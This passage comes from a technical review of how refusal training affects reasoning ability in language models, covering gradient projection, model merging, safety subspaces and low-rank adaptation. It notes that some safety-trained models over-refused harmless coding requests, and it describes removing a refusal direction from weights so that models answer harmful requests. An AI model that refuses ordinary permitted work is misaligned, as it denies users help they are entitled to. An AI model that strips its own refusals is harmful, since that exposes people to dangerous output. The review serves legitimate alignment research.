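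Unlike the other two methods, this protection does not require small steps, because if every step satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, so does their sum. In practice, the protection is only approximate. A thousand examples contain many more tokens than a layer has inputs, so ordinary text uses nearly every direction at least slightly. Niu and colleagues therefore treat any direction with an eigenvalue below 0.0005 as unused.

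Qwen2.5-7B was trained with reinforcement learning on safety data alone. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores are the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better. W-DOOR and BFPO are earlier safety methods, and BFPO also trains on helpfulness data.

| Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.83 | 41.88 | 81.65 | 74.80 | 24.07 |
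| W-DOOR | 0.51 | 15.00 | 57.85 | 37.15 | 22.23 |
| BFPO | 11.33 | 34.31 | 83.85 | 74.55 | 24.36 |
| NSPO | 0.50 | 19.54 | 81.96 | 75.05 | 24.05 |

W-DOOR and NSPO reached the same safety on HarmBench, but W-DOOR halved the MATH score while NSPO left it intact. Llama-3-8B also became much safer with NSPO and lost less than half a point on MATH. The NSPO results are strong counterexamples to the idea that a chat model must get worse at mathematics to refuse more. However, none of the 14 benchmarks tests over-refusal, so the models may have become too cautious in ways that mathematics problems would not reveal.

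W-DOOR differs from NSPO in more than projection. Niu and colleagues provide a closer comparison by running NSPO's reinforcement learning without projection. The models became safe but lost a lot of general ability. Adding a penalty on KL divergence from the original model preserved ability but made safety much worse. Only projection kept both safety and general ability. However, the paper gives two values for the strength of the penalty, 0.1 and 0.001, and a penalty that was too strong would make this alternative to projection look worse than it is.

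Two further experiments varied how much the method protects. Building $K$ from more examples preserved more ability but made the models less safe, and lowering the eigenvalue threshold had the same effect. This may be because refusal needs some of the directions that ordinary text uses. But a tighter constraint also leaves less room to learn anything, so the same pattern might appear if the models were learning another skill, such as Portuguese.

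### Measuring the conflict directly

Better scores after projection are indirect evidence of conflict. A direct test would record the inner product at each layer throughout training. SAVeR² computes an inner product at every step, but Yichen Sun and colleagues do not report how often it was negative or how large. Guanglong Sun and colleagues leave such diagnostics to future work.

The cosine between two gradients is also hard to interpret when it covers every weight in the model, because it can be far larger than chance and still too small for projection to change the gradient much. For seven billion weights, the average absolute cosine between random directions is about 0.00001. A measured cosine of −0.006 would be about 600 times that size, but projection would remove less than 0.01 per cent of the gradient's squared length.

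Noise makes the problem worse. The gradient from one batch of examples is the task's average gradient plus a part specific to that batch. Suppose the batch-specific parts are unrelated and make up 99 per cent of the squared length of both gradients. The measured cosine is then a hundredth of the true one, so a strong conflict of −0.6 would look like −0.006. Researchers can check for this by comparing two batches from the same task. In this example their cosine would be 0.01, and dividing −0.006 by 0.01 would recover the true value of −0.6.

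Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that cosines over all weights were near zero and tried a narrower measure. They subtracted a chat model's weights from those of the pretrained model it came from to get the direction that would undo its later training. They compared this direction with the gradients of harmless fine-tuning examples, using only the 1,000 weights that the later training had changed most in a given part of the network. With 1,000 weights, the chance level is about 0.025.

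In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the top-$k$ cosine for one attention matrix averaged 0.276 for examples with large gradients and 0.244 for examples with moderate gradients. For the last MLP in Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 0.104 and 0.102. In the middle layers of both models, the values were close to zero, between −0.024 and −0.004. Any overlap therefore seems to depend heavily on the layer, which an average over the whole network would hide.

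This experiment does not measure conflict between refusal and reasoning, because the direction covers everything the model learned after pretraining, including how to hold a conversation, and the examples were general instructions. Bach and colleagues interpret the positive cosines as a pull back towards the pretrained state, which is correct only if they first reversed the sign of the gradients. Training moves weights against the gradient, so without that reversal, a positive cosine means that a training step would move the model further from its pretrained state.

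A top-$k$ cosine can have the opposite sign to the full inner product. For example, the vectors $(2,1,1,1)$ and $(1,-1,-1,-1)$ agree on the first vector's largest entry, with a product of 2, but their full inner product is −1. The full inner product determines whether the loss rises, so the top-$k$ cosine is better for finding where gradients overlap than for predicting lost ability.

To apply either measure to the safety tax, researchers would compute gradients from refusal examples and from math problems at several points in a training run. All examples would be in the model's own words, and an unrelated task would serve as a control.

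### Other reasons projection might help

Projection may work partly because it adds reasoning training. When the gradients conflict, the formula adds a positive multiple of $g_{\text{reas}}$ to the refusal gradient. In the first example, it added $(0,1)$, which is one step of reasoning training, so adding the two gradients would have given the same result, $(3,0)$. Projection is therefore a form of replay, the practice of mixing old training data with new, in which the amount of reasoning training added depends on the size of the conflict.

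Guanglong Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with ordinary replay of 10,000 general examples. In the two-stage Qwen run, replay brought SimpleQA back to 3.49 per cent, slightly above OGPSA's 3.03. But IFEval recovered only to 56.93, compared with 63.96 for OGPSA, and the StrongReject score was 24 points lower. So choosing the general examples well seems to matter more than using many of them. A fairer comparison would replay the same 400 examples that OGPSA used, because the 10,000 included none of the truthfulness data.

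Another possible explanation is that projection preserves ability by making the steps smaller, since it never lengthens a gradient. If so, a lower learning rate might preserve as much ability. Niu and colleagues report that NSPO moved the weights further than reinforcement learning without projection, which would rule out this explanation. However, they judged the distance from t-SNE plots, which do not preserve distances reliably. Measuring the length of the total weight change would settle the question.

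Bach and colleagues tested step size more directly, but for the opposite problem, loss of safety during harmless training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four tasks in turn, including GSM8K, and averaged the success rate of harmful requests over the run. The average was 36.7 per cent with ordinary training and 31.2 per cent when they capped the length of each gradient. It fell to 10.2 per cent when they trained on only the fifth of examples with the most typical gradient lengths, compared with 31.1 per cent when they chose examples at random. The choice of examples therefore mattered much more than the length of the steps. The examples that reduced safety were mostly from short-answer tasks, where the chat model would normally have written more. This mismatch in format could explain the result without any special conflict between the tasks and refusal.

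The mathematical guarantee behind SAVeR² and OGPSA is also limited to the first-order term for one step, and to the examples in the batch. It assumes that the model moves exactly along the projected gradient, but Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's step separately. For example, a reasoning gradient of $(1,1)$ and a projected refusal gradient of $(2,-2)$ are orthogonal. Dividing the refusal gradient's entries by 4 and 1 gives $(0.5,-2)$, which conflicts with the reasoning gradient again.

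Even with exact steps, the curvature term remains. Yichen Sun and colleagues prove that over $T$ steps the total safety tax is at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t^2\,\lVert d_t\rVert^2,$$

where $d_t$ is the full update direction at step $t$ and $L$ limits how sharply the reasoning loss can curve. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves this bound if the gradients stay about the same size. The bound is reassuring for small steps but does not guarantee that the tax is negligible in a real run.

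Curvature may matter most in the models with the most reasoning ability to lose. A model that has just finished reasoning training is near a minimum of its reasoning loss, where the gradient is close to zero. Projection then has almost no first-order conflict to remove, but a large move in any sharply curved direction still raises the loss. The reasoning gradient grows only after some damage has occurred. OGPSA's results are consistent with this. When Guanglong Sun and colleagues computed the reference gradients once without updating them, the SimpleQA score after supervised fine-tuning was 1.02 per cent, barely above the 0.79 per cent without projection. Updating them every 30 steps raised the score to 3.61 per cent.

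Two skills can conflict at one point in training and yet be fully compatible. Suppose a model has weights $x$ and $y$, a reasoning loss of $x^2/2$ and a refusal loss of $(x+2y)^2/2$. Both losses are zero at $(0,0)$, so the same weights can do both tasks perfectly. At $(1,-1)$, the reasoning gradient is $(1,0)$ and the refusal gradient is $(-1,-2)$. Their inner product is $-1$, so a step of refusal training makes reasoning worse. Projection removes the first entry of the refusal gradient, so training changes only $y$ and reaches $(1,-0.5)$, where the refusal loss is zero and the reasoning loss is unchanged. The conflict came from the path that training took, and following the unprojected gradient would have made reasoning worse unnecessarily.

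## Task vectors, model merging and the search for a safety subspace

In model merging, developers train separate copies of a model, one for each skill, then combine their weights. This avoids conflicts between successive stages of training.

### Adding and averaging weights

Ilharco and colleagues introduced the basic method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023). Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the starting model, and let $\tau_{\text{ref}}$ and $\tau_{\text{reas}}$ be the task vectors (the weight changes) from refusal training and reasoning training. The merged model is

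$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda_{\text{ref}}\,\tau_{\text{ref}} + \lambda_{\text{reas}}\,\tau_{\text{reas}},$$

where each coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much of a task vector to add. No further training follows.

Weight averaging is a special case, since the average of a model before and after refusal training is $\theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_{\text{ref}}$. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin and colleagues found that this kind of averaging balanced alignment against lost ability better than the other methods they compared.

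Interpolating between the weights before and after refusal training might work because of the curvature of the losses. Suppose that refusal training starts from the best weights for reasoning and ends at the best weights for refusal, and that both losses are quadratic along the line between them. At a fraction $\lambda$ of the way along, the damage to reasoning is $\lambda^2$ of its full amount, and $(1-\lambda)^2$ of the refusal loss remains to be removed. Halfway along, the model has 75 per cent of the improvement in refusal and 25 per cent of the damage to reasoning.

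A successful merge is strong evidence against a capacity limit, but a failed one is much weaker evidence for it, because the merged network was not itself trained. Adding a task vector at reduced strength can also weaken its skill, even when no other vector is added. A good experiment would therefore also test the reasoning vector at the same strength as in the merge, first alone and then with a vector from an unrelated skill.

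### Merging a safe model with a reasoning model

In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for safety and merged it with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DARE, one of the methods they compared, randomly deletes most of each task vector and scales up the rest. The HarmBench score is the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, and lower harmfulness scores are better.

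| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | HarmBench | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 69.42 | 74.00 | 13.33 | 8 | 1.18 |
| Reasoning model | 87.23 | 86.20 | 60.00 | 46 | 1.91 |
| Linear merge | 50.42 | 43.80 | 0.00 | 31 | 2.08 |
| Task arithmetic | 62.17 | 42.80 | 6.67 | 40 | 2.31 |
| DARE | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.54 |
| ReasonAny | 86.28 | 69.40 | 33.33 | 8 | 1.19 |

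DARE's perfect HarmBench score is an artefact of broken output. The linear and task-arithmetic merges are more informative. Both had lower mathematics scores and higher harmfulness scores than either parent. This doesn't fit a simple trade-off between refusal and reasoning, in which a merge should fall between its parents.

Several features of the experiment could explain the failures. The task-arithmetic merge included only 30 per cent of each task vector, while ReasonAny added its selected changes at full strength. The parent models also had different starting points. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, so subtracting the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B gives a task vector that includes the effects of that pretraining as well as the reasoning training. The figures are also suspect, because the three simpler methods have exactly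 the same GSM8K and MATH-500 scores in a separate table of merges with a biomedical model, and two different merges are unlikely to produce identical scores by chance.

At 14 billion parameters, where the starting points match, plain task arithmetic worked much better. Its merged model scored 81.96 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 86.43 for the reasoning model, and 9 per cent of HarmBench requests succeeded, compared with 6 for the safety model and 21 for the reasoning model. The linear merge scored 50.57 per cent on GSM8K but 80.80 on the much harder MATH-500. A model that can solve competition problems can still do school arithmetic, so the low GSM8K score probably reflects the form of its answers.

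Junyao Yang and colleagues attribute ReasonAny's success to where the reasoning weights lie. They measured each weight's effect on the loss by the average size of its gradient over 100 examples. ReasonAny keeps the reasoning changes in the 5 per cent of weights with the smallest gradients on reasoning data, and the safety changes in the 5 per cent with the largest gradients on safety data. It discards any weight that appears in both sets.

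The main evidence comes from adding parts of the reasoning task vector to the starting model. Changing only the 10 per cent of weights with the smallest gradients produced a model that scored 83.18 per cent on GSM8K. Changing those with the largest gradients made the score collapse.

But when a weight's gradient is small, a small change to that weight barely affects the loss, so changing only such weights may leave the starting model largely as it was. That model could already solve most GSM8K problems; Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) measured its score at 69 per cent in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. Harder problems are a better test of whether merging preserved the reasoning ability, and the ReasonAny merge did much worse on them than the reasoning model. It solved 10 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 18 for the reasoning model, and scored below even the safety model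 on MATH-500.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, also select weights before merging. They multiply each weight by its gradient, take the absolute value as a measure of importance, and keep the changes to weights that are important both before and after fine-tuning. They then exclude weights that are important for more than one skill. The table shows merges of a Llama-3-8B chat model, which supplies the safety training, with versions trained on mathematics and code.

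| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.05 | 24.56 | 21.50 |
| Mathematics | 79.00 | 36.72 | 42.00 |
| Chat and mathematics, task arithmetic | 54.59 | 16.77 | 26.50 |
| Chat and mathematics, LED-Merging | 49.89 | 16.12 | 21.00 |
| All three, task arithmetic | 13.12 | 9.92 | 32.00 |
| All three, LED-Merging | 52.39 | 15.08 | 20.75 |

When all three models were merged, LED-Merging kept four times as much of the GSM8K score as task arithmetic did. Qianli Ma and colleagues attribute such losses to collisions between neurons for safety and neurons for other skills. However, adding the code model caused most of the drop under task arithmetic. Without the code model, task arithmetic produced a merged model that was slightly better at mathematics than LED-Merging's, but less safe.

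The chat model also solved about as many GSM8K problems as the mathematics model, around 80 per cent, but merging the two produced a model that solved only about half. Refusal probably doesn't explain this loss, since the chat model, the safer of the two, was already good at the task. The two models may instead have learned incompatible ways of working through a problem or presenting an answer.

The same method made a Mistral-7B merge much safer than either parent. On HarmBench, 16 per cent of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 55 per cent for the chat model and 46 per cent for the mathematics model. Because the merge refuses so much more often, it may also refuse harmless requests, but none of the study's benchmarks test for that.

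### Orthogonal changes can still interfere

*RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the task vectors of reasoning models and instruction-tuned chat models. The vectors' main directions had a cosine similarity below 0.1 in every layer and module. This suggests that the two kinds of training change mostly different directions in the weights, but the paper does not report what similarity to expect by chance, and instruction tuning teaches far more than refusal.

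In 6.4 per cent of responses after a plain merge, the 7-billion-parameter model omitted the marker that closes its chain of thought. Without that marker, the reasoning can run into the answer and break instructions about length or format.

The merge lowered the average over six mathematics benchmarks only slightly, from 64.75 to 64.22 per cent. Junyao Yang and colleagues used the same reasoning model and the same chat model, which they fine-tuned for safety, but their task-arithmetic merge lost 25 points on GSM8K. The difference is probably due more to how the models were merged than to any deep incompatibility between them.

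Orthogonal task vectors can interfere because orthogonality concerns the weight changes, not the inputs that those changes act on. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose that two training runs change its weights by

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The changes are orthogonal because they alter different entries. But for the input $(1,0)$, $A$ adds $(1,0)$ to the output and $B$ adds $(0,1)$. Suppose the original output was zero, and a neuron in the next layer computes $\max(0,\ y_1 + y_2 - 1.5)$ from the two outputs. With only one change, as in each fine-tuned network, the sum $y_1 + y_2$ is 1 and the neuron stays at zero. With both, as in the merged network, the sum is 2 and the neuron's activation is 0.5.

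Changes in different layers can interact too, even though they have no weights in common. If one run adds $A$ to a layer $W_1$ and the other adds $B$ to the next layer $W_2$, then, ignoring any non-linearity between them, the merged network computes

$$(W_2 + B)(W_1 + A) = W_2W_1 + W_2A + BW_1 + BA.$$

Neither fine-tuned network contains the term $BA$. Therefore, although Mou and colleagues found that refusal training with LoRA can produce a nearly orthogonal weight change, this alone does not guarantee that reasoning will survive.

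To protect a behaviour, a weight change must not alter the layers' outputs for the inputs that the behaviour depends on. Niu and colleagues impose this condition during refusal training. RAIN-Merging, by Zhehao Huang and colleagues, imposes it only at the markers around the chain of thought. It removes the part of the chat model's task vector that would change the layers' outputs there, then scales what remains according to how much each attention head attends to the instructions. After the merge, every response in the test included the closing marker. Average scores rose from 44.12 to 48.11 per cent for instruction following and to 68.75 per cent for mathematics. Huang and colleagues did not measure refusal, so these results show only that reasoning can survive a merge with a chat model.

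### Looking for a safety subspace

Some defences assume that safety training changes a particular subspace of the weights, which later training could avoid. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They started from the difference between each chat model and its pretrained base. For some models, they also used the change produced by fine-tuning the base on safe replies only.

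A weight change in one layer is a matrix. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of pieces ordered by size, each of which reads one input direction and writes to one output direction. Let the columns of $U_k$ be the output directions of the $k$ largest pieces. For a later weight change $\Delta$, the part that writes to those directions is

$$P_k\Delta = U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta,$$

and $\Delta - P_k\Delta$ is the part that writes elsewhere.

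They trained each chat model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. Then they kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside the candidate subspace. If the subspace affected only safety, this part should preserve the effects of harmful training but not those of mathematics training. As controls, they used random subspaces of the same size, which captured about as much of each weight change's squared length as the candidate subspace did.

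The table shows the results when the subspace contained half of the available directions. GSM8K scores, in per cent, are for the mathematics-trained models. Harmfulness scores, from 1 to 5, are for the harm-trained models. "Full" means the whole weight change was kept.

| Model | GSM8K: before / full | Alignment subspace / random | Harmfulness: before / full | Alignment subspace / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
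| Llama-3.2 1B | 13 / 36 | 25 / 22 | 2.80 / 4.07 | 3.51 / 3.34 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20 / 30 | 26 / 25 | 1.74 / 3.41 | 2.61 / 2.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47 / 61 | 55 / 53 | 1.55 / 2.09 | 1.92 / 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 / 72 | 65 / 64 | 1.47 / 2.16 | 1.81 / 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 / 81 | 76 / 75 | 1.30 / 2.12 | 1.66 / 1.48 |

The alignment subspace preserved more of both effects than a random subspace did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that its directions are powerful for learning in general, and that directions that strengthen safety also strengthen mathematical ability and harmfulness.

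Their figures are less symmetrical than that conclusion suggests. On average, the alignment subspace preserved 54 per cent of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 30 per cent for the random one, and 47 per cent of the gain in mathematics, compared with 35 per cent. Its advantage was about twice as large for harmfulness, and the mathematics advantage was only one to three points in any model. The directions clearly don't serve safety alone, but they may be specially connected to it.

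In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay in the alignment subspace. Mathematics scores and harmfulness fell together. Removing the alignment directions lowered mathematics scores more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. The size of the fall is uncertain because the tables for this experiment show both scores rising as the subspace grows, as would happen if the directions were kept rather than removed. In two of the models, general knowledge scores and refusals of harmless prompts barely changed, so a general loss of ability or over-refusal does not explain the results.

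The version based on safe replies is a poorer test because the training made the model only slightly safer. Llama-2 7B had a harmfulness score of 3.54 after this training, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the official chat model. The resulting weight change may not contain the directions that strong refusal depends on.

The projection also restricts only the directions a change writes to, not the inputs it responds to. The changes for refusal and mathematics could write to the same output directions in response to different inputs. That would explain how Niu and colleagues' method, which restricts the inputs, could teach refusal without harming mathematics.

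### Measuring the overlap of two subspaces

Safety might still have its own subspace somewhere other than in the main directions of the alignment change. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the weight changes from alignment, harmful training and mathematics training in pairs. For each change they took enough of its largest directions to account for a chosen share of its squared length. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ dimensions, their *mode subspace overlap* is

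$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}.$$

It is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when the smaller lies inside the larger. When each subspace is a single direction, it equals the squared cosine of the angle between them.

The chance level follows from the earlier result for random directions. The matrix $Q_1^{\top}Q_2$ has $k_1k_2$ entries, and for random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space each squared entry averages $1/d$. Dividing the total by the smaller dimension gives

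$$\mathbb{E}[\text{MSO}] = \frac{\max(k_1,k_2)}{d}.$$

Two random planes in three-dimensional space have an average overlap of 2/3, because they always share at least a line. Two random 1,000-dimensional subspaces of a 2,048-dimensional space have an average overlap of 0.49. A large overlap between large subspaces can therefore arise by chance.

Every pair overlapped more than expected by chance. The strongest overlap was between mathematics training and harmful training or, for the models trained on safe replies, between mathematics training and safety training. This pattern held in every layer, and when the researchers used direct preference optimisation to make a 1-billion-parameter Llama model safe. If alignment and harmful training changed safety in opposite directions along one subspace, those two should have overlapped most.

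Part of the overlap between mathematics and harmful training may arise because both runs began from the same chat model and used the same settings. That cannot explain the overlap between safety and mathematics training, which had different starting points. Comparing two unrelated harmless skills, such as translation and mathematics, would show how much overlap fine-tuning produces in general.

The final test compared the models' activations at the last generated token on 5,000 prompts from each of three sets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful or toxic text. Activations for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics.

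This test could easily miss a refusal direction. Suppose the activations for every set have 99 per cent of their squared length spread evenly over the same ten directions, and harmful prompts have the remaining 1 per cent along one extra direction. Subspaces that capture 95 per cent of the squared length would overlap completely and leave out the extra direction, even though it separates the sets perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a single direction can control refusal in a given model. They object to the stronger claim that a stable subspace holds safety and nothing else.

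### A stable subspace and an exclusive one

A subspace is stable if the same directions matter for safety before and after further training. It serves safety alone only if changing the weights within it affects safety but leaves other skills intact.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, found a stable safety subspace. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medicine, law and code in turn. Before each stage, they used the gradient for each of 500 safety examples to find the directions in which small weight changes would most alter the model's replies. About eight of the 131,072 directions in a typical LoRA layer accounted for 90 per cent of the total effect. After all three stages, the directions still had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the original ones, compared with 0.006 for random subspaces.

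Protecting these directions also reduced the loss of safety. Ordinary LoRA training lowered a combined score for refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias from 91.4 to 43.6. When Guo and colleagues removed the protected directions from every gradient, the score fell only to 79.6.

But the model also learned less medicine, law and code. Its average score across the three rose from 38.2 to 58.3, compared with 62.7 after ordinary training, so the protection reduced the gain by 18 per cent. As with OGPSA, protecting so few directions could have this effect only if the new skills used them unusually heavily. Relaxing the protection in layers that mattered less for safety raised the subject average to 60.8 and the safety score to 82.4.

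The choice of examples may explain why the subspace is not exclusive to safety. The 500 examples included helpful replies to harmless prompts as well as refusals, so the directions may support chat behaviour in general. Directions that a model needs to write grammatical English would probably be stable too, and protecting them would help preserve its refusals. Building a second subspace from the helpful replies alone would show how much of the benefit depends on refusal.

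Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, used a much narrower subspace. They compared chat models with public versions whose makers had removed a refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ from the weights. Removing $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ from a layer's output changes the layer's weights from $W$ to $W - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}W$. The difference, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}W$, writes only to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, so the subspace should consist almost entirely of $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. They measured an effective dimension of about 1.01, which is consistent with this.

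Removing the main direction from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 20 to 64 per cent, while its GSM8K score fell only from 80 to 79 per cent and its MMLU score from 74 to 73. This is the weight-space counterpart of Arditi and colleagues' result, and it nearly meets the standard for exclusivity, at least on these two tests.

The subspace also contained little of the mathematics task vector, only 0.12 per cent of its squared length. The figures for code, medicine, finance and law were almost the same. Eight random directions in a layer with 3,584 outputs would capture 0.22 per cent on average, so the overlap is no greater than expected by chance. If refusal and mathematics compete in these models, they do not seem to do so by writing to the refusal direction.

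But this narrow subspace does not contain everything that keeps a model safe. Yu Ma and colleagues also tested a Qwen model that had been fine-tuned to remove its refusals. The model answered 63 per cent of harmful requests, though only 0.1 per cent of its task vector's squared length lay in the subspace. Merging 60 per cent of that vector into the original chat model raised the share of harmful requests answered from 20 to 47 per cent. Removing the part inside the subspace before merging lowered that share only to 45 per cent.

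Mathematics training can also weaken refusal through weight changes outside the safety subspace. In Mistral-7B, the mathematics task vector overlapped with the subspace as little as in the other models, but merging 60 per cent of that vector into the model raised the share of harmful requests answered from 48 to 65 per cent. Similar merges lowered the share in Qwen and Llama, though mostly because of how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Yu Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's weaker safety training, which almost any merge could erode.

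## Confining refusal training to a few parameters

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety subspace in weight changes that training had already made. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the change before training begins. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two small trainable matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The developer chooses the rank $r$ and a constant $\alpha$ that sets the strength of the update. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 40 million entries, but at rank 1 the trainable matrices $B$ and $A$ have only 14,000 in total.

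At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $\mathbf{b}$ and $A$ is a single row $\mathbf{a}^{\top}$. For an input $\mathbf{x}$, the update adds $\alpha(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{b}$ to the layer's output, so it depends only on the input's component along $\mathbf{a}$ and changes the output only along $\mathbf{b}$. Inputs orthogonal to $\mathbf{a}$ produce the same output as before. If an update this small can teach a model to refuse without harming its mathematical ability, learning to refuse does not require the model to give up reasoning. A failure would be weaker evidence, because refusal might need a few more directions.

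### Rank-one updates in reasoning models

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested this on three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, two based on Qwen (7 and 14 billion parameters) and one on Llama (8 billion). They trained on DirectRefusal, the dataset with the six-word chain of thought. The LoRA runs made ten passes through the data and applied rank-1 updates to the MLP layers only. For comparison, they also fine-tuned all the weights for five passes, as Huang and colleagues had done.

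On 310 harmful requests from StrongReject, the LoRA models became about as safe as the fully fine-tuned ones, and a second set of harmful requests showed the same pattern. Their scores on AIME 2024, GPQA and two coding tests stayed close to the original models' scores, whereas full fine-tuning lowered them. With LoRA, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on every reasoning test, while the 14-billion-parameter model lost a little in coding and the Llama model lost a little on AIME. Lee and colleagues' results agree, since DirectRefusal never lowered their LoRA-trained models' scores by more than five points.

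Some of the damage from full fine-tuning was over-refusal. The standard software for the coding tests starts each answer with a sentence introducing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence because it made the fully fine-tuned models write code that they would otherwise often have refused to write. They suspect the sentence inflated the coding scores of safety-trained models in the SafeChain paper, which may partly explain why that paper found no loss of reasoning while Huang's group found one.

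The comparison may also overstate the harm from full fine-tuning. Both kinds of run used the same high learning rate as Huang's group, and full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have preserved more reasoning ability.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then compared updates of different ranks in the 14-billion-parameter model, using the best checkpoints from each set of runs. Rank 1 gave the best combination of safety and reasoning on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. In an earlier version of the paper, ranks 1, 4 and 8 performed about equally well, while rank 64 was less safe and scored lower on GPQA. Rank 64 may have been less safe because of the scaling formula. With $\alpha$ fixed at 16, the multiplier $\alpha/r$ is 16 at rank 1 and 0.25 at rank 64, so the rank-64 update starts out much weaker.

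Adding LoRA to the attention layers as well made little difference. Each MLP in these models has three matrices. The gate and up-projections each expand the incoming vector, the network multiplies the two results entry by entry, and the down-projection shrinks the product back to the vector's original size. Training only the up-projections worked better than training all three, while training only the gate or down-projections worked worse.

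On AIME and GPQA, updating only layers 17 to 32 of the model's 48 worked as well as updating every layer, though it did slightly worse on coding. Updating layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40 gave clearly worse results. This fits *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, in which Qi, Wu and colleagues found that many of the parameters that matter most for safety are in middle-layer MLPs. They also found many in the attention layers' value matrices, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test separately. Differences between LoRA settings are less certain than the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, because AIME has only 30 problems and picking the best of ten checkpoints favors lucky scores.

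A rank-1 update may be enough because the model can already recognise harmful requests, so the update only has to connect that recognition to a refusal. The recognition could rely on weights the model also uses for mathematics, so LoRA's success doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who found no subspace used only for safety.

### What spare rank does

Full fine-tuning changed the 14-billion-parameter model in many more directions. To count them, Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the *intrinsic dimension*, or stable rank. For a matrix $M$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, it is

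$$\text{intdim}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Three equal singular values give an intrinsic dimension of 3, while the values 3, 1 and 1 give $11/9 \approx 1.2$, because one direction dominates. For most of the model's weight matrices, the change from full fine-tuning had an intrinsic dimension between 40 and 100. That is far more than 1, but far less than the roughly 1,250 expected for a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix of random numbers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman conjecture that the unnecessary directions disturb weights that reasoning needs.

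They support this with a theorem about linear regression. The model is a single matrix $W$, and there are two tasks, a base task that stands for reasoning and a fine-tuning task that stands for refusal. Each task has correct weights $\Theta$ and a subspace $\mathcal{V}$ that contains the relevant part of its inputs. The inputs have variance $s^2$ inside $\mathcal{V}$ and a little noise, of variance $\sigma^2$, outside it. Writing $P$ for projection onto a subspace, the expected loss is

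$$L(W) = s^2\lVert P_{\mathcal{V}}(W-\Theta)\rVert_F^2 + \sigma^2\lVert P_{\mathcal{V}^\perp}W\rVert_F^2.$$

The first term measures errors on the task, and the second penalises any weights that respond to the noise. Let $C = s^2\lVert\Theta\rVert_F^2$, the loss of a model whose weights are all zero, and suppose $C$ is the same for both tasks.

Training starts at the correct weights for the base task. During refusal training, those weights respond only to noise, so the second term pushes them towards zero. Full fine-tuning eventually erases them, and the base-task loss rises to at least $C$.

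LoRA can't erase them all. If refusal needs an update of rank $r_{\text{ft}}$ and the developer allows rank $r$, training uses $r_{\text{ft}}$ directions to learn refusal and the spare ones to erase the base task's largest directions. Apart from a term that vanishes as the noise gets smaller, the result is

$$\text{base-task loss} \;\le\; C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{ft}}}{\text{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{base}})}.$$

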